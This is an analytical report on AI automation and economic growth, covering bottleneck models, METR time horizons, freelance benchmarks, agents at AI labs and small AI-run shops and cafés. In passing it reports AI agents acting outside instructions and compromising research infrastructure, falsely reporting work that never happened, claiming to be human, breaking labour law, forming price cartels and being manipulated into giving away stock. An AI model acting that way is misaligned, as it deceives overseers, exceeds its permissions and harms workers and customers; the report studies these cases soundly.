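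Coey (2026) raises a different objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In the simulations, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would direct their research at the bottlenecks. The two-input example suggests they would have good reason to, since when M is 100, another tenfold increase in machine work adds only 0.7 to output, but doubling the human work adds 7.8. Anyone who could automate the human tasks, or help people do them twice as fast, would profit greatly. Coey also proposes treating AI as a stock of digital workers that investment can expand, but concedes that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

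### When machines can do every essential task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that bottlenecks will eventually stop depending on people. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and making decisions. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, and he suggests that the arts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary.

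His argument has two premises. The first is that AI will be able to do every kind of work for some finite amount of computing power, including physical work, with computers controlling machines. The second is that computing power will grow without bound. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q ÷ α

where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power assigned to the task, and α is the computing power needed to match one unit of human work. A very large α only delays automation. If α is infinite, machines can never do the task.

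The earlier example shows what this changes. Keep the human share at 10 percent and ρ at −1, but suppose machines can also do the human tasks, at the extravagant cost of 1,000 units of machine work for each unit of human work. At first it makes sense to leave those tasks to people. Once there are about 95 units of machine work, with output at 9.1, it starts to pay to move some machines over. From then on, output is very close to

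Y = (total machine work + 1,000) ÷ 120

The 1,000 is the amount of machine work that would be needed to do people's part. Output reaches 92 with 10,000 units of machine work and about 840 with 100,000, so it is no longer capped at 10, even though ρ hasn't changed. If everyone stopped working when machine work was at 100,000 units, output would fall by about 1 percent, which is what Restrepo means by saying that people would not be missed.

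People's total pay in this example rises from 0.1 to about 8.3 and then stays there while output keeps growing. The labour share rises from 10 percent to 91 percent and later falls to 1 percent. So even a high and rising labour share would not be evidence that an economy will always need people. Restrepo reaches a similar result more generally, with pay depending on how much computing power a worker saves and the labour share tending to zero. He also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. That conclusion is less secure if people also have to compete with machines for land or energy.

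Restrepo argues that machines would eventually be used for all bottleneck work, even if people and machines at first specialized in what each does relatively best, as trading countries do. If people alone did some of that work, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else kept growing, so it would eventually be worth using machines for it too, however inefficient they were.

Both premises, that machines can do every essential task at a finite cost and that computing power keeps growing, could fail. Tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be hard for machines, an observation that gives *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) its name. If there is even one essential physical task that machines can't do at any finite cost, people remain necessary no matter how much computing power there is. If computing power levels off, a high but finite cost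 could be enough to keep people in work.

Restrepo's figures also suggest that abundance may take a while. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ calculations a second, citing an estimate for early 2023, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the world's computers equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. He gives 10¹⁸ for the world's computers in 2007, which means capacity grew about a thousandfold in 16 years. At that pace, matching eight billion brains would take roughly 26 to 37 years from 2023. However, an economy wouldn't need to replace every brain, and the growth rate could rise or fall.

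### Tasks that buyers or laws reserve for people

Some tasks might stay human even if machines could do them well, because buyers want a person or the law requires one. Restrepo argues that enough computing power could make up for the absence of a therapist's "human touch". He imagines an AI system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse better medical care for a sick child because no human gave it.

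This is fairly convincing when people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but less so when the person is part of what they are buying, as at a football match or a live concert. Restrepo relies here on thought experiments rather than data on how much extra buyers pay for a human. Still, a taste for human performers would preserve some jobs without stopping factories from building more factories. It would limit growth only if people cared less and less about additional goods that machines could make.

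Laws can affect more of the economy, because a government can require human involvement in any task, including one that every business needs. *GATE* (2025), which models the effects of AI automation on growth, leaves out rules that might restrict the automation of lawyers' or judges' work but names them as a possible addition. Restrepo suggests that judicial work may be supplementary. That seems right if courts can stay the same size while trade grows, but if disputes multiply along with transactions and each needs a human judge, judges' time will limit how much the businesses that rely on them can produce. Legislators could lift that limit, and pressure to do so would grow as delays became more costly. Legal limits may therefore not last as long as technical ones, at least where people value the extra output more than the human judgement.

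### The assumption that decides between them

Jones and Tonetti disagree with Restrepo less than their papers' titles suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, and Restrepo's conclusion fails if machines can never do some essential task. Both results depend on whether humans must keep doing any bottleneck task, either because no amount of computing power can do it or because people won't let machines do it.

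Most of the available evidence concerns how well tasks can replace one another. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that found a mean elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper bounds for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The share of business income that goes to computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent despite enormous growth in computing, as one would expect if σ is below one. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, throughout the spread of electrification, engines and computers. This is good evidence that human bottlenecks limit output while they exist, but it is little evidence about whether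 they will last, because none of those technologies could do nearly everything a worker does.

Growth figures may not soon show whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures: one in which 3 percent of tasks always need people, one in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and one in which machines eventually do everything. If progress continues at the pace of private business, growth looks the same in all three for about 75 years. The paths separate by the middle of the century only if progress is as fast as in the computer industry.

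Evidence about particular tasks is more useful. Jones and Tonetti suggest several that may stay human for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Progress on rewiring would matter most for a machine economy, which depends more on electrical maintenance than on childcare or dementia care. To see the trend, researchers can measure how long AI agents work before someone has to check or correct them. The important question is whether human time per unit of output keeps falling or levels off. If the steelmaker's three-minute check took three seconds, one person could approve 1.9 million orders a year instead of 32,000, but the check would still limit output.

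## How long AI agents work without human help

How much human time a unit of output takes depends largely on how much an AI agent can finish before someone has to step in. Researchers have measured this most carefully for software tasks, where a computer can check the result. They have less evidence about paid freelance work and about what agents do day to day inside AI companies, though both are closer to the work an economy needs.

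### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the idea, defines the 50 percent time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has about even odds on a task that takes a person two hours. This doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

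To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. Most tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a result that a computer can check. An agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In essence, the curve is

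P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter time at which P is 0.8.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the 50 percent horizons of successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

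The 12-hour figure is much less certain than the earlier ones, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to find the 50 percent point, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours would get similar results on a set with few tasks that long, and any measured difference between them would depend on a handful of tasks. Twelve hours is therefore a rough estimate, and about the longest that this set of tasks can support.

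Estimates of shorter horizons also change a little. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. Such revisions are probably why METR's explanation of its method gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, while Lee gives three hours.

The doubling time is also hard to interpret because equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, recent gains are more impressive than earlier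 ones of the same proportion.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. The people METR times have little background in the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's newest evaluations, which add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

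### Reliability over many steps

A firm that wants to leave an agent alone needs it to succeed much more than half the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. A curve through those two points gives about 7 minutes at 90 percent and 7 seconds at 99 percent. The 99 percent figure is only illustrative. METR doesn't publish one because the estimate would depend too much on its exact method and on any faulty tasks. Newer models do better. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 percent horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours.

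Suppose the steelmaker's purchasing agent has to get ten steps right to restock some bearings, and succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that all ten steps succeed is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent. To complete the whole order 80 percent of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 98 percent of the time.

If a checker catches every error and the agent can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The chance of completing all ten steps then rises to 66 percent. The table also shows the results when the checker misses some errors, assuming it never rejects good work and each new attempt has the same 80 percent chance of success.

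| Attempts allowed at each step | All ten steps succeed: checker catches every error | Checker catches 90% of errors | Checker catches half of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 66% | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 92% | 74% | 30% |
| No limit | 100% | 78% | 31% |

Accurate checking soon matters more than the number of attempts. If the checker misses half the errors, the agent completes fewer than a third of its orders even with unlimited retries, because undetected mistakes carry over to the next step.

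Real errors are not independent, which can make retrying less useful. METR reports that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50 percent. Unlimited retries with perfect checking would raise that to 67 percent. A person or a better model would have to do the remaining third.

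However, agents do better on long tasks than multiplying their success rates on short ones suggests. By that calculation, Opus 4.5 would get ten 27-minute tasks right in a row 11 percent of the time. Those ten tasks add up to four and a half hours of work, yet Opus 4.5 completed about half of METR's single tasks of nearly that length. Two likely reasons are that agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes, and that failures are concentrated in particular tasks rather than spread randomly across all of them.

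Retrying also requires that a mistake can be undone. An agent can easily rewrite faulty code and run it again, but one running a shop may not get its money back after paying the wrong supplier. If people do the checking, their available hours limit output, as they did for the steelmaker's orders.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on whole projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI assembled 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* says the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, so the average project took about 25 hours and paid roughly $600. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation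 rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent automated 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had automated 38, or 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3 percent. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, so the index covers a fairly wide range of people's work.

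Some of the increase probably comes from better equipment. The newer models had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this review loop because agents tend to overrate their own work, and found that it improved the results.

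The failures show that a result can look plausible and still be far from acceptable. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. In another, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was crude and misshapen.

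An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this, and AI systems are not yet good at that kind of checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators about earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, nearly three times the score human evaluators gave, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8 percent, more than twice the human score. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but a firm that used it to approve finished work would accept a lot of bad work, as in the last column of the table.

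The low success rate also raises the cost of each acceptable project. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent all of that every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average of roughly $600 for the freelancers. The true cost is probably lower because most projects finished within the budget, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 acceptable deliverables among the 240.

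Time horizons don't predict success on these projects, because the models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones. A skilled musician can transcribe music quickly and current models can't, but the models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. An agent's 12-hour horizon in software is therefore poor evidence of what it can do in architecture.

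OpenAI's GDPval is another test of realistic professional work that uses human experts as graders. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports results for a variant, GDPval-AA v2, as Elo ratings, which come from comparing models in pairs. Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861, over 100 points more than Fable 5. Under the usual Elo formula, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. Elo ratings rank models against each other but don't measure how often a client would accept their work, so a highly rated model could still fail most freelance projects.

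The two tests could produce different results even if both reported the share of acceptable work. Suppose a project has four parts and an agent does each part acceptably 60 percent of the time. The agent would score 60 percent on a test that grades each part separately, but 13 percent on one that requires all four parts to be acceptable, if the errors are independent. The mix of work also affects the scores, because many freelance projects require operating graphical software, which is among the things agents do worst.

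Even an AI with a perfect score on either test would still need people for some work. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed both tests and a similar one, and concluded that the tasks were too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions. Before the AI starts a task, someone has already decided what the client wants, collected the files and written the instructions, which can be a large part of an office job.

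### Agents at work in AI laboratories

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research, where the instructions are often less precise. OpenAI, which has published the most detailed figures, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. In the same report, published that September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

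The interns often needed help. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Task lengths are the time a person would have needed, as in METR's tests. Agents can therefore have a high success rate while relying on a lot of human direction, so how often they succeed alone is a more useful measure for an economy with few workers.

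OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rates differed greatly by type of work, as shown below with additional figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

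| Type of work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

The human hours that agents save depend on both their success rate and the time people spend checking their work. Suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, for a total of 300 hours. Agents try all of them, a person spends 15 minutes checking each result, and people redo the failures from scratch. At a success rate of 23 percent, the team still needs 256 hours, a saving of 15 percent. At 46 percent it needs 187 hours and saves 38 percent, and at 79 percent it needs 88 hours and saves 71 percent. If each check took an hour instead, the saving at 46 percent would shrink to 13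 percent. Real savings may be larger, because correcting a failed result is often faster than starting again.

The improvement since March may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI itself warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned to choose tasks that suit the agents, the success rate would have risen even if the agents hadn't improved. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to decide which tasks had succeeded, though only where it could find evidence of the outcome. The Center for AI Safety's experience with its automated judge is a reason for caution about such scores, especially for newer models.

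Naam argues from these figures that time horizons badly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that agents reach 80 percent success on real research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. The horizons he extrapolates from a general index of AI ability are 33 and 41 times longer. The four-hour horizon for Mythos Preview is 15 times the OpenAI figure, though the models are different.

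Naam is probably right that a time horizon measured on clean software tasks is a poor guide to unaided work in a company. Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task lengths, because, he notes, an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the kind of programmer METR times. But an agent that often needs help can still save its user a lot of time. When OpenAI's survey asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount.

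In November, METR published a heavily redacted study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi's commentary on the study, reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Whatever the cause, faster progress does not measure how long agents work without human help, because a laboratory could double its pace while its researchers spent all day directing them.

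People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers also told the company that agents lacked "research taste" and produced work that needed close review before anyone built on it. Supervision also matters because agents sometimes acted outside their instructions in 2026, and in one case compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

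METR's November tests suggest that models are weak at judgement, and that researchers don't keep this work for themselves just out of preference. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding it automatically for correct answers. Training it to choose a research direction is harder, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

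AI has started to contribute to research ideas, at least in one area. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers on the same stage described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Teams working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Infobae reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

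## Shops and companies run by AI agents

An agent that runs a shop has to deal with whatever comes up over many months, including suppliers, late staff and customers who want a discount, and its mistakes cost money. Researchers at an AI company, by contrast, can choose which tasks to give an agent and do the rest themselves. Most of the public experiments with AI-run businesses involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models by putting them in charge of real ones. The businesses are tiny, but they show in some detail what people had to do to keep them open.

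### An office shop at Anthropic

In spring 2025, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over the company's chat system. When it needed shelves filled, it messaged Andon Labs, whose employees came to the office to do it. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

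Claudius lost money, mostly in ways a human shopkeeper would have avoided. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. When employees began ordering cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, it quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold the cubes at a loss. It also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. On an item that costs $2 and sells for $2.50, that discount turns a profit of 50 cents into a loss of about 12 cents. After a customer pointed out the problem, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days.

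The AI agent also made stranger errors, for a time telling customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. One night it claimed to be a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out exactly what triggered this episode.

Anthropic thought better tools and instructions would fix many of the failures, and its *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that tested this idea. Claudius now ran on newer models and had a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which made its prices higher and its delivery estimates longer, but also more realistic. Anthropic counts these compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business grew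 to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But when Claudius asked permission to treat customers leniently, Seymour refused over a hundred requests and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gives up the whole sale rather than part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses, so Seymour was the kind of checker that misses most errors.

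People checked the agents' work more reliably. Anthropic withheld access to a payment system so that Claudius had to go through a person to buy anything. Staff also stepped in when the agents were about to break the law. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After an employee talked Claudius into announcing that a colleague had been elected chief executive, the project's overseers had to put Seymour back in charge.

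Anthropic then gave the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* to test it on customers the company didn't control. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. Anthropic's own employees had by then grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which partly explains the office profits, but a shop on a public street can't count on such customers.

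### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened a shop run by an AI agent on 1 April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease on a store in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood for $7,500 a month. It then gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a payment card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude models, did much of the setup. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), it advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 applicants by video with its camera off. It turned down physics and computer science students because they had no retail experience. It also found painters online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

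The people it hired did the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a visit in April, when attendants greeted customers and restocked shelves. Staff also unlocked the store each morning and watched for shoplifters. Customers had to pick up a telephone and pay through Luna, even when a clerk was at the counter. When a reporter from the news site SFGate tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the store didn't sell lollipops.

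The clerks also corrected Luna or worked around it. Luna mistook a built-in electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked one clerk to pick it up. The same clerk sometimes ignored requests to check the back room because that would have left the shop unattended. He told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. Another employee said she had to "boss the boss" more than in a normal job, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Some of the human direction therefore came from employees who were supposed to take orders from Luna.

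etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports revenue of about $20,000 after five months, or roughly $130 a day. Luna had estimated that the store needed about $500 a day to break even. That may be too low, because if goods cost half of what they sell for, $500 in sales leaves $250, which covers only the rent. The choice of goods and prices probably hurt sales. The store asked $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, and Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle.

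RetailOwner's *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reports that Axel Backlund, co-founder of Andon Labs, thought Luna could do each task of running a shop but might lack something more strategic. This fits the evidence fairly well, since Luna could find a supplier, set a price and fill a shift, but the shop had little that people wanted to buy.

### How much Andon Market lost

Reports disagree about the store's finances. Entrepreneur says it was "down $62,000", while Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200. SFGate and etailment also put the remaining money at about $60,000. Entrepreneur's figure is therefore almost certainly the amount left, after the balance had fallen by just under $40,000.

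The full loss was larger. If the store took in $20,000 and its balance fell by $38,800, then about $58,800 left Luna's account. The table compares this with what the store must have cost to run. The wage figure is an assumption based on one clerk working 50 hours a week at $20 an hour. The other figures come from the lease and from etailment.

| Cost over five months | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
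| Rent | $37,500 |
| AI use | $20,000 |
| One clerk on duty | $22,000 |
| Total before buying any stock | $79,500 |

The total is more than the account paid out, even without the candles, the books or the painters. Andon Labs must have been paying some of these costs separately, unless wages were far lower than assumed. The AI bill is likely one of them, since etailment describes it as money Andon Labs owes to Anthropic. On these figures, the store really lost about $60,000, not counting the cost of its stock.

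The AI alone cost about as much as the store took in, and possibly much more, since SFGate's reporter found revenue lagging far behind the AI bill. The store was too small to support either an AI or a human manager, even though the AI, at $4,000 a month, may well have cost less than a human store manager in San Francisco would.

Lenient management can't explain much of the losses, and the lack of customers mattered far more. Petersson blamed the losses on leniency and a lack of business intuition, according to Ynet. Luna excused 27 late arrivals, which would have cost $540 in total if each had cost an hour's pay at $20. Luna also approved every request for time off, which sometimes left the store with no staff and forced it to close. At $130 a day in sales, a week of closures would have cost less than $1,000.

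### The dismissal at Andon Market

In August 2026, newspapers and websites reported that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy after the store opened but had stopped applying it (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its records for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *The First Human Fired by AI* (Pirate Wires, 2026) reports that Andon Labs said Luna had "needed a nudge", and that Luna advised having a person speak to the worker.

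Luna did only part of the work of dismissing a worker for lateness. After people noticed the problem, Luna found the rule and judged the case. People then approved the decision and told the worker. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Reports differ on what Luna did beforehand. Stan mentions months of warnings and extra training, while etailment says the 27 late arrivals passed without any warning.

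Luna was still lenient when running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July, an employee told Luna they expected to be half an hour late, then opened the store 91 minutes late. According to News Anyway, Luna recorded this as "no issue".

Luna also broke California labour law by letting an employee who was saving for a car work every day in May, according to LobsterBlog, a newsletter. It posted an employee's salary in a chat channel that other staff could read. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees made sure of it themselves. An automatic system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. Andon Labs also employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

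### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000 and put an AI agent, Mona, in charge. Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with bakeries and advertised for baristas, who made the coffee and took instructions over chat. Business was good at first, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the first two weeks as a success.

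By 12 May, however, the café had spent over $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of the spending was the normal cost of opening, but Mona had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

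Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the cause was the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Once an earlier order drops out of that text, the agent can't take it into account unless it looks the order up. A shop can fix this particular problem with a stock list, much as Claudius improved once it could always see what its goods had cost.

Mona's later decision to stop ordering any fresh food did more damage. Over the summer it had detected that the café was throwing away unsold pastries. By November the only food left was a chocolate ball in plastic wrapping, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). Groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

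Suppose the café buys 20 buns for $2 each, sells 14 of them at $5 and throws away the rest. It takes in $70 and spends $40, so it makes $30 despite wasting almost a third of the buns. If it orders none, it avoids the waste but loses the $30 profit, along with the coffee sales to those 14 customers. Mona had in effect pursued low waste, which matters only as a means to profit. A person with some experience of cafés would probably have noticed the empty display within a day. The baristas did notice it, but they didn't control the orders.

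*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café now has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days Mona's AI use costs at least as much as the café takes in. The café sold about $200 worth a day in its first four weeks. If a typical purchase is $6, it now sells less than $60 worth on most days. Andon Labs had since moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the display was still empty.

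### Companies and markets of agents

In all these businesses, people dealt with an agent every day and could see some of its mistakes. The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something closer to a company without people by filling nearly all the posts at a start-up, HurumoAI, with AI agents. By his account, they gave him progress reports on software development and user tests that never happened. A shop owner can check such reports against the till. If the reports go only to other agents, nobody may find out that they are false until a customer or a bill arrives.

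Agents can trade with each other without supervision when the stakes are low. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each gave a Claude agent a company-funded budget of $100 and a list of belongings to sell and things they might buy. For a week, the agents advertised items, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone to approve them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

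People gave all their instructions beforehand, in interviews of under ten minutes. The interviews took at most 11.5 hours in total for 186 deals, or less than four minutes per deal, and nobody had to be available while the agents bargained. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The average price was around $20, so such a mistake costs little and skipping approval made sense, though it might not for a steelmaker's orders. Participants still had to bring in their goods and swap them in person.

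In some test runs of the experiment, Anthropic gave half of the participants a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, compared with $38 for the weaker one. People with the weaker model did not notice and rated their deals just as fair. Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. If this holds in larger markets, people who leave trading to agents could lose money for years without realizing it.

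Testing AI agents in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a long time. Anthropic describes Project Vend, the office shop that came later, as the next logical step. In a simulation, researchers can give every model the same starting position and repeat the test, and an agent can fail without harming anyone. In one run, a Claude model tried to report a daily charge of $2 to the FBI, according to Latent Space, a technology podcast. In others, competing agents formed cartels to keep prices up.

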